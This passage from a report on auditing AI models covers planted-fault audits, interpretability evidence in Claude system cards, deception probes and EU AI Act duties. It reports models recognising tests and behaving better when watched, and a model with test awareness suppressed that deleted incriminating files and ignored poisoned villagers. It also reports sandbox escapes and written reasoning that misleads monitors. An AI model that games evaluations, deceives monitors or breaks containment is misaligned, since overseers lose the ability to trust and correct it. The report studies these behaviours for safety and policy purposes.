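A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and most planted models have no special training to exploit this. A real model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could therefore pass an audit that catches every planted fault. Petri's transcripts are still easy to tell from real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditing agent real system prompts, tools and code, which raised their measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8%.

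### What 18 out of 20 would show

Even so, planted faults are the best available way to measure an auditor. Suppose a regulator has experts plant a different fault in each of 20 copies of a model, and the auditor finds 18, a measured detection rate of 90%. With so few cases, the true rate for faults of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. For the regulator to be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, the auditor would need to find all of 29 faults, or 59 of 61. AuditBench's 56 models would provide less evidence than 56 separate cases, because they have only 14 different behaviours among them.

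If an auditor finds nothing in a new model, the chance that it still has a hidden objective depends on how common hidden objectives are, which nobody currently knows. Suppose 100 models in 1,000 have one. An auditor with a 90% detection rate would miss 10 of them. If the auditor never flags a sound model, 10 of the 910 clean reports would be wrong, so a clean report would lower the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to about 1%. At a detection rate of 68%, it would lower the chance to about 3%.

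The type of fault matters even more. The investigator's average success rate on AuditBench's hardest group was about 22%. If real hidden objectives are as hard to find as those, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 8%, despite the auditor's excellent score on easier cases. The regulator should therefore look closely at the two faults the auditor missed. If they were the only two in the set that disappeared whenever the model recognised a test, the auditor found no faults of that type.

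The set also has to include copies without planted faults, since otherwise an auditor who reported a fault in every model would score 20 out of 20. It has to stay secret too, because auditors who practise on a public set will get better at that set. A regulator would therefore need new faults for each round, planted in a model similar to the one awaiting release. Only the developer can supply such a model or let someone else train copies of it.

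## Claude's release assessments: evidence from inside the model

The experiments with planted faults were research, and no release depended on them. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also looked inside models it was about to release, and it publishes some of the results in its system cards, the reports on testing and risk that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was its first to include such evidence, and the company believed this was the first such examination of a frontier model before release. Anthropic calls the work a white-box audit, although its own researchers did it.

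### What researchers measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5

As training went on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often that a scenario looked like a test, and in those cases it rarely took a harmful action. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* puts the rate of such remarks at about 13%, much higher than for earlier models. Because suspicion may go unstated, Anthropic's researchers also looked for it in the model's internal activity.

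The researchers compared the final model with a copy saved early in the last phase of training. Using a sparse autoencoder, they measured which features had become more active on each set of test prompts. Several of the features that grew most related to fakery. One, labelled "fake or suspicious content", responded to false statements and made-up terms. Others responded to fiction, machine-generated text and online discussions of AI safety. On one set of tests, they measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the increase could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested. The features' activity hardly changed on ordinary documents.

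The researchers had to pick these features out of longer lists, however. Only two of their four are among the ten features that grew most on that set of prompts. The other eight include features for colons in data files, JavaScript code and the ends of polite requests. Some of the features that shrank were more reassuring. One responded to text from mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters, and Anthropic takes its decline as a hint that the model had really improved.

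The researchers also used a technique from the interpretability company Goodfire that exaggerates the difference between two models. A language model gives every possible next token a score before turning the scores into probabilities. If an older model gives a token a score of 2 and the new one gives it 3, the technique adds the difference to the new score and uses 4. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the older model, the exaggerated version of Sonnet 4.5 described scenarios as tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and earlier in its answers. In one case it identified a test that Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may have internally treated the scenario as a possible test without writing that down.

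### Suppressing the suspicion

To see whether these features affected the model's behaviour, the researchers suppressed the signs of suspicion and watched what it did.

One way the researchers found the relevant activity was to run the model on "The following is a fictional scenario" and on the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional", then subtract the second pattern of activity from the first. Suppose two neurons have the values (3, 1) for the fictional sentence and (1, 1) for the real one. The difference, (2, 0), represents the direction "fictional rather than real". If the values during a test are (4, 5), subtracting that direction gives (2, 5), which should push the model towards treating the test as real. An actual layer has far more than two values, and the researchers subtracted the direction at every token. They tried four directions of this kind and ten features from the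 sparse autoencoder.

The first set of tests tempted the model to misbehave. In one, the model plays a company assistant that has been passing proprietary techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, and a maintenance window would let the assistant delete the files without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete them, but with one direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted them.

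| Test | Unaltered model mentioned a test | Harmful actions, unaltered | Harmful actions, suspicion suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten features chosen at random and saw no harmful actions in roughly 1,000 runs of the temptation test, so chance or general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the 8–9%. Subtler damage is harder to rule out. The model deleted the files without writing any reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual, and the researchers accept that the intervention may have impaired its thinking. They also chose the intervention's strength by trial and error. The direction meant to represent test awareness might also represent something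 about ethics, in which case suppressing it would make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to test awareness.

The researchers repeated the experiment in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. In one scenario, the model managed mining equipment in the Democratic Republic of Congo and learned that toxic runoff was reaching villages. Normally it called the scenario a test and declined to take part. When the researchers suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, it kept maximising production after reading a clinic's report of 47 poisoned patients.

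In most of the new failures, as in this one, the model went along with a harmful instruction or a leading scenario rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic therefore suspects that recognising a test mainly makes the model keep its ethical principles in mind. It found no growth in features related to deception or secrecy, but calls these experiments far from airtight.

### How the evidence affected the release

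Anthropic concluded that test awareness explained some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. Its main reason was that even with this awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4, which took harmful actions in about 11% of the temptation tests and over 40% of the sabotage tests.

The sabotage comparison is convincing, since a few per cent is far below 40%. The temptation comparison is much weaker. Nine harmful actions in 100 runs would be consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 16%, so the test can't show that Sonnet 4.5 was better than Sonnet 4 once it took the scenario seriously. Altering another direction, or several at once, might also have produced a higher rate than any of the 14 tested. When the researchers altered an earlier snapshot in the same way, it did worse than Sonnet 4 in some cases.

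Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 flags its own AI safety tests* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester that examined the model before release, also could not rule out that test awareness partly explained its low rates of deception. Apollo could raise this doubt from the model's behaviour alone, but estimating the effect's possible size required Anthropic's access to the model's internals.

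Anthropic released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 protections and described its safety profile as substantially improved. Its stated thresholds for choosing that level concern dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons. The internal evidence made the company's claim about the model more accurate, which is useful to anyone who relies on the card, but Anthropic did not set a rate of harmful actions under suppression that would have delayed the release.

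### From Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5.2

Later cards show the same problem growing. In October 2025 Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The company explains, in a passage from the card that Willison quotes on his blog, that the model often said it was in a test and probably suspected it even when it didn't say so, so it could not be trusted to behave the same way in a real emergency.

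A month later, Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. It also used internal features to investigate cases in which the model had left out troubling information, including some about Anthropic. Suppression made Opus 4.5 mention tests less but hardly changed its behaviour. In Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, deception reportedly rose more under suppression than in any earlier Claude model. An auditor could not have assumed that the effect measured in one model would be the same in the next.

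The company moved the work earlier for Claude Mythos Preview, also in April 2026. *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of that model's card, describes 24 hours of testing before Anthropic's staff could use the model in agentic tools. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel and found no coherent misaligned goals. They missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, lists some of the features Anthropic found in the model, such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* points out that Mythos could also act on a suspicion that it was being tested without showing it in its written reasoning.

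Internal evidence is only part of Anthropic's argument. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons to think that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how the company trained the current models, and its assessment of those models. Interpretability contributes to the last of these. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of what its models had done in cybersecurity evaluations, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The estimate was still "low" three weeks later in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

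The newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as one model with two sets of safeguards. Internal evidence is now routine. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of the automated behavioural tests, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. cheema reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The score does not measure whether the choices became better or worse.

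That gap matters for the card's most encouraging result. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment, and gave them tasks, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Nearly all of the fall came between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, whose test-awareness scores were almost the same. This counts against test awareness as the main cause, though only modestly, because the awareness scores come from different tests.

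The UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Mythos 5.2 before release. METR's findings in the card concern the model's capability to automate AI research. According to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version that was better at such research than the released one, and seems to have been able to run few tests. He also notes that Anthropic presents its argument about misalignment as a list of changes since earlier models. He thinks this is reasonable when releases are so frequent, but fears that each small change will be approved without enough scrutiny until the original argument no longer holds.

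### Written reasoning as a trace

These assessments use internal evidence to answer general questions about a model, but an auditor who wants to know why a model rejected one loan application needs to trace that particular output. The easiest place to look is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether such reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They gave models questions with a hint about the answer and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and left out that they had used the hints.

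The 25% figure may understate how faithful the reasoning is. In July 2026 Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can shape a model's written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that the original test counted as unfaithful were faithful by other measures. This may reassure researchers somewhat, but it does little for a loan applicant, who needs the explanation to name the factor that decided the case.

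Reading a model's reasoning sometimes helps monitors catch problems they had missed when they saw only its actions, as in research at ICML, a machine-learning conference, that Exame mentions. But the reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's work. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result. The monitor may have accepted plausible explanations for actions it should have reported.

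An auditor can still use a model's written reasoning as a lead, by changing a factor it names and seeing whether the answer changes. But the auditor learns very little if the reasoning leaves a factor out. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the institute's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

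### Linear probes and the problem of rare lies

A linear probe looks for deception in the model's internal activity instead of relying on the model's own account. Researchers collect examples of honest and deceptive answers and record the model's internal activity during each as a set of numbers. They then fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones. For a new answer, they calculate the same sum and flag the answer if the sum passes a threshold. The probe works much like the credit score in the first section, except that its inputs are the model's internal values.

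The best results come from probes cited by Seth and Sankarapu, which caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios and raised false alarms on 1% of honest ones. If half of the answers in a test are deceptive, about 99% of such a probe's alarms are correct.

In real use, deception should be far rarer. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. Among a million answers:

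- 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are honest, and the probe flags 9,999 of them.

The probe raises 10,094 alarms, and 95 of them, about 0.9%, are correct. If a person takes five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 840 hours, or nearly nine hours for each deceptive answer found. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500.

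An auditor could not reliably detect the deception by counting alarms without checking them. A model that never deceived anyone would set off about 10,000 alarms in a million answers, give or take 100 by chance, and the deceptive model's 10,094 falls within that range. The auditor would also need to know the false alarm rate for ordinary use very precisely, and a small change in what users ask about could shift the count by more than those 94 extra alarms.

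Another check on the flagged answers would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to the probe's. With the same error rates, it would leave 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones. But two probes trained on similar examples will probably make similar mistakes, and some of those mistakes come from the model itself. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 describes how the model's internal activity conflated role-play with deception, so a probe might flag a novelist's request for a lying villain.

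A probe's alarms are more likely to be correct when the auditor has chosen the test. If the auditor sets up 200 situations in which lying would benefit the model, and a bad model would lie in half of them, most alarms would be correct. But the situations are artificial, so the model may recognise them. A probe also detects only the kinds of behaviour covered by its training examples, so someone has to suspect deception and collect examples of it before a probe can detect it.

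### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being given examples of each one. Take the first section's toy network, with French as (1, 0), medicine as (−0.5, 0.87) and threat as (−0.5, −0.87), and suppose an auditor sees the values (1, 0) but does not know which features are present. French at strength 1 would produce these values, but so would French at strength 2 with medicine and threat at strength 1 each, because medicine and threat partly cancel French. A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct the values while keeping the total strength of the features low, so it uses French alone. It also has to learn the features' directions from millions of examples, because nobody supplies those directions.

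The method's most useful result in a release assessment probably came from Sonnet 4.5. It pointed to a growing representation of fakery in the model that nobody had labelled in advance, and suppressing one of the features it found changed the model's behaviour.

The autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, though, and what it leaves out may matter. Another model usually writes each feature's label from examples that activate the feature, and the label can be too broad or wrong. Seth and Sankarapu list studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, or no better than random baselines, on practical tasks. They also cite evidence that automatically labelled features are poor detectors of deception. Interpretability tools also had weak results in AuditBench.

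### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs come closest to tracing an output step by step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built a replacement for parts of the model, with readable features in place of the original neurons. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and drew these contributions as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the answer. They removed weak arrows and grouped related features so that a person could read the diagram.

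For example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model's output changed to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, and it is the kind of explanation that the loan officer in the first section lacked.

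Another graph showed how much a model's own account can differ from its computation. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

The researchers estimated that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. An auditor with 20 disputed decisions could therefore expect a useful explanation for perhaps five, and could not choose which five. The number may be lower, because the prompts were short and a decision about a loan or a job may depend on pages of text. At the time, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of even a few dozen words.

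The replacement also differs from the original model. Some of the computation ends up in error terms that nobody can interpret, and the graphs do not show how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. A clear graph may therefore omit the step that mattered, so it remains a hypothesis until researchers test it on the original model, as they did with the California swap.

### Whether interpretability is ready

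In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something like a brain scan for AI models that could find a tendency to lie or seek power. He hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Developers could then use it to check whether training had worked, as doctors use a scan to check a treatment. Such a scan would be particularly valuable for testing models that had learned to do well on behavioural tests.

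In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic makes the more modest and better supported claim that looking inside a model can reveal where behavioural tests may fail to predict real use, and can help researchers improve those tests. For example, the suppression experiment identified tests on which the model's good behaviour partly depended on suspicion, and others, such as the one on financial crimes, on which suppression made no difference.

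By March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after finding that classifiers built on their features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, especially requests unlike the training examples. Seth and Sankarapu describe a wider shift at DeepMind, from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to developing methods that prove useful on a specific task. They regard Anthropic as the main exception among the largest developers.

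The two companies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. DeepMind's researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it, so a probe should outperform a sparse autoencoder there. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know what had changed in a model during training, and they could not have trained a probe for a change they had not yet thought of. DeepMind's result is a good reason not to use sparse autoencoders to flag known problems, but a weaker reason not to use them to look for unexpected changes to investigate.

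If a tool misses harmful intent that researchers already know is there, its failure to find an unknown goal is weak evidence that no such goal exists. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a model. Amodei's scan would need to detect faults far more consistently than auditors have detected planted ones.

Seth and Sankarapu take a position between the two. They consider interpretability necessary for showing that a model has no hidden objective, but not mature enough to show it alone. They would first add probes and similar tests to the voluntary arrangements under which outsiders already examine models, and not yet require them by law. Outsiders would need access to the model's weights and internal activity, and test examples that the developer had not seen. They generally do not get these under current rules. With that access, an evaluator could have suppressed other directions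 in Sonnet 4.5 to find out whether 9% was the worst case.

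## The EU AI Act: legal duties to evaluate and to explain

Seth and Sankarapu find current rules inadequate, including the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is probably the most detailed law so far on what companies must show about an AI system before they sell it. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems and to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, and AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, count as posing systemic risk if they are among the most capable. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the bank or employer that uses it the "deployer".

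Some of these duties concern performance, which a provider can test. Others require people to be able to interpret or explain an output, which no current method reliably allows for a large model.

### Who checks what, and from when

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them days before that date.

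| What the duties cover | They apply from | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and most other sensitive uses | December 2, 2027 | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | December 2, 2027 | An outside body, or the provider if it has followed official standards |
| AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts | August 2, 2028 | Whoever the law on that product requires |
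| General-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | The developer, with outside evaluators if it has signed the Code of Practice |

For most high-risk systems, then, the Act doesn't require an audit in the sense of the first section, because the provider assesses its own work. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, then signs a declaration that the system conforms. New York requires employers to get an independent audit of a hiring tool, while in the EU the tool's vendor can assess it, though against a much longer list of requirements.

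The outside bodies, which the Act calls notified bodies, have more power than New York's auditors. Under Annex VII, they can run their own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy them. If all other reasonable means fail, they can also ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, which amounts to white-box access.

In July 2026, European standards bodies had still not finished the technical standards for the Act. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that these standards will set out how providers can comply, and that following them will create a presumption of conformity once the EU has published them in its Official Journal. The European Union's Omnibus gives their lateness as one reason for the new dates. The first draft standard to reach public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management, so it mainly concerned procedure.

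Systems already on sale get a further exemption. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same tool without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to release early and to describe later changes as small.

### Accuracy, robustness and transparency

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to state the expected accuracy in the instructions for use, along with the metrics and any known circumstances that could affect accuracy.

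Current methods can supply this evidence. Suppose a provider tests a credit-scoring model on 3,000 randomly chosen past loans, and it correctly predicts whether the borrower repaid for 91% of them. Its accuracy on loans of this kind is very probably between 90% and 92%, whether the model is a points formula or a neural network. The test leaves out applicants whom the lender turned down, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Nobody can know whether 91% is appropriate until a standard specifies the accuracy required.

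Robustness is harder, because Article 15 also covers attackers who craft inputs to make a model fail. Testing cannot show that no such inputs exist. But the article requires measures against them only where appropriate, so a provider can probably comply by documenting its defences.

A bank that turns a general chatbot into a credit-scoring system becomes the provider of that system and needs help from the chatbot's maker. Under the Omnibus, the maker must supply technical documentation, information on known failure modes and targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

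Article 13 also requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such features could leave this description out. An auditor can check from documents alone whether the instructions are complete, but finding out whether deployers interpret the output correctly requires testing them.

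### What it takes to interpret an output correctly

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Point 4(c) of the current wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output".

The article does not define a correct interpretation. Suppose a credit model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 30%. A modest reading requires the loan officer to know that about 30 in 100 applicants with this result failed to repay, and that the model is less reliable for, say, the self-employed. A demanding reading also requires the officer to know why this applicant got 30% rather than 10%.

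A provider could test the modest reading by experiment, without tracing how the model reaches its outputs. It might give loan officers, some with an explanation tool and some without, 200 past applications along with the model's outputs, 40 of which are badly wrong. It would then count how many of the 40 the officers catch and how many sound outputs they reject. If officers with the tool catch 12 and officers without it catch 11, the tool hardly helps them catch errors.

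For a large model, no current method can meet the demanding reading reliably, not even attribution graphs.

Seth and Sankarapu point out that the clause sets no threshold for how faithful an interpretation has to be. A provider could therefore technically comply by supplying a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that seem to have affected the output most. Such a map can look convincing even when it reveals little about the model. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods for making these maps produced much the same map after the model's weights were replaced with random numbers.

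However, the paper leaves out two qualifiers. Overseers need this ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the clause refers to the interpretation tools and methods "available". These qualifiers make it hard to read the clause as requiring a method that nobody has, but they also make it easier to comply with a poor method.

Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, but that is little use to someone who cannot tell a sound output from a bad one. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, people who work on AI governance say that oversight relies on the overseer's AI literacy, training and authority. The Omnibus relaxed the Act's general duty on AI literacy, so companies must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level. It did not change Article 26, which requires deployers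 of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### What a court accepts as an explanation

A ruling on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the best guide to how judges might interpret a duty to explain. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

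On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the Court thought it could be enough to tell customers how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the firm claimed trade secrets, it could not simply refuse to explain, but had to submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

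By this standard, a few well-chosen comparisons might count as an explanation, but a full log of a model's computation does not. The small network from the first section gave a score of 62 to an applicant with an income of $50,000, two missed payments and four years in the job. Suppose the lender again requires 75. Someone who can only query the network will find that the score would have been 77 with one missed payment instead of two, and that an income of about $72,000 would also have been enough. The lender can tell the applicant both facts without examining the network's weights.

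Both statements are true, but the lender can choose which to give. A model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs that someone could change together, and the lender could mention a harmless pair and omit a more troubling one.

A large language model adds other problems. Its input may be a letter and ten bank statements, and it may give different answers to the same application. Suppose the lender runs the application 200 times and gets 140 rejections, then removes one missed payment, runs it another 200 times and gets 80 rejections. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that the missed payment raised the chance of rejection from about 40% to about 70%, but most people would find that an odd reason for being refused a loan. The lender also can't just pass on the model's own explanation, because the Court requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, and models' explanations often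 omit factors that influenced the output.

So for a large model, someone could probably produce the kind of comparison the Court suggested, but nobody could reliably state the principles behind the model's decision. The judgment leaves some doubt about whether the comparison would be enough without the principles.

A lender can avoid the problem by using the language model only to extract the applicant's income, missed payments and years in the job from the documents, then applying a points formula to these numbers. The lender can explain the formula exactly, and the applicant can check the numbers.

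The AI Act adds its own right to an explanation in *Article 86* (European Commission). People significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might answer that its officer relied mainly on an AI score and a short work history. It is debatable whether the bank must also explain the score. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. Consumers would struggle to do that if nobody explained the score.

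Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit its practical effect. Article 86 will probably matter most where a person makes the final decision, because the GDPR right in C-203/22 concerns automated decisions.

It is also unclear when people can start to use the right. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave the date as August 2, 2026, and the Omnibus's explanation of its new dates does not mention Article 86. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that nobody has the right before then.

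### Duties on the most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The article does not require them to prove that a model has no hidden objective. A developer that looks for one with the best available methods and finds nothing has met the duty to evaluate, even if those methods are weak.

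The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details. Signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. The risks that signatories must assess include loss of control over a model, for example because it deceives people. Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the Code's process, or they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

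The Code calls for evaluation teams to have adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its gradients and a version with few safeguards. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. But signatories have to give internal access only "as appropriate", and they are the first to judge what is appropriate. The exception for similar models may matter even more. When a developer releases a new version every month or two, each may be similar enough to the last to avoid outside testing, even though the differences accumulate across versions.

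Article 92 also lets the Commission's AI Office examine a model itself, either to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. The office can appoint independent experts and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. That seems broad enough to cover the model's weights. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

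The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only on August 2, 2026. According to Data Protection Report, the Commission's one-year grace period for signatories of the Code ended the same day. The courts have not yet had time to settle what counts as an adequate evaluation. National enforcement depends on authorities that many countries were slow to set up. In July, a year after the original deadline, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) listed only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania as having fully notified the Commission of their contact points. Nobody can enforce the duty to make outputs interpretable before December 2027.

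### Testing the claim of an audit gap

In a May 2026 position paper, Seth and Sankarapu, who both work for the AI company Lexsi Labs, try to measure how far such rules go beyond what outsiders can check. They list 21 instruments, from the AI Act to voluntary guidelines in Japan, and compare the access needed to produce the evidence each one accepts with the access that outside evaluators routinely have. They rate an instrument green if evaluators have enough access, amber if they could get it through special arrangements, and red if the necessary access is not available at scale.

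None of the 21 is fully green. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, comes closest because it mostly sticks to claims that behavioural tests can support. But the coding does not consistently follow the paper's own rule, as four of the rows show:

| Instrument | Access that the evidence assumes | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Behavioural and documents | Amber |
| California's SB 53 | Behavioural and documents | Red |
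| EU Code of Practice | Behavioural | Amber |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Behavioural | Green and amber |

The paper gives Article 55 and the Californian law different colours, although both assume the same access. According to the paper, nine instruments, including the Code of Practice, need only behavioural access. Outside evaluators have that access, so all nine should be green under the paper's rule, but eight are amber and AI Verify is only partly green. The entry for the Code is doubtful anyway, since the Code also mentions gradients and internal activity.

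Seth and Sankarapu also make plainer mistakes. In the text they count four red rows, although the table has three, and they describe the Californian law as having no civil penalties, although it allows up to $1 million per violation. They acknowledge that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts, and the red row for Articles 14, 16 and 43 of the AI Act was not among them.

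The colours seem to depend partly on the separate question of whether the evidence could show that a model has no hidden objective or dangerous tendency. The paper rates the Californian law red by treating a developer's risk report as if it implied that the model has neither. But a law can require a developer to assess a risk without requiring proof that the risk is absent. Most of the 21 instruments are also voluntary guidelines, principles or strategies, which cannot oblige anyone to prove anything.

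Seth and Sankarapu accept that a developer can comply with a law while its safety claims remain unverified, and that regulators may have deliberately chosen to check procedures. Their narrower point holds despite the errors in the coding. If a developer reports that it tested for deception and found none, readers may take this as proof that there is none. Giving auditors more access would not solve this by itself, since auditors who could examine and retrain a model have also missed planted faults.

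They propose that laws should state what behavioural tests can establish, and set different standards for narrow claims and for claims that something is absent. They also outline a pilot in which a developer would claim, for example, that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The developer would support the claim with the probe, alteration test and before-and-after comparison that they recommend for audits. An outside verifier would repeat all three in a sealed computing environment, limited to about one day's use of a high-end chip. The verifier would publish the result even if the evidence did not hold up.

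The pilot would give verifiers useful practice, but it would not test the claims that worry Seth and Sankarapu most. It covers only properties that a verifier can check on a set of test cases, and ordinary testing can already measure refusals. Nobody knows how to write test cases that would settle whether a model has a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and small-scale alteration tests are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, which are probably smaller than most of the models under Article 55. If the pilot fails, they want governments to narrow the claims that developers have to support.

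### Whether the Act demands the impossible

Current methods can supply nearly everything the Act demands. Articles 13, 15 and 55 mostly require documents, tests and reasonable precautions, and Article 14 refers to the tools available. A greater danger than impossible requirements is that weak evidence will be accepted, because there is no agreed threshold for being able to "interpret" a system's output and most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves.

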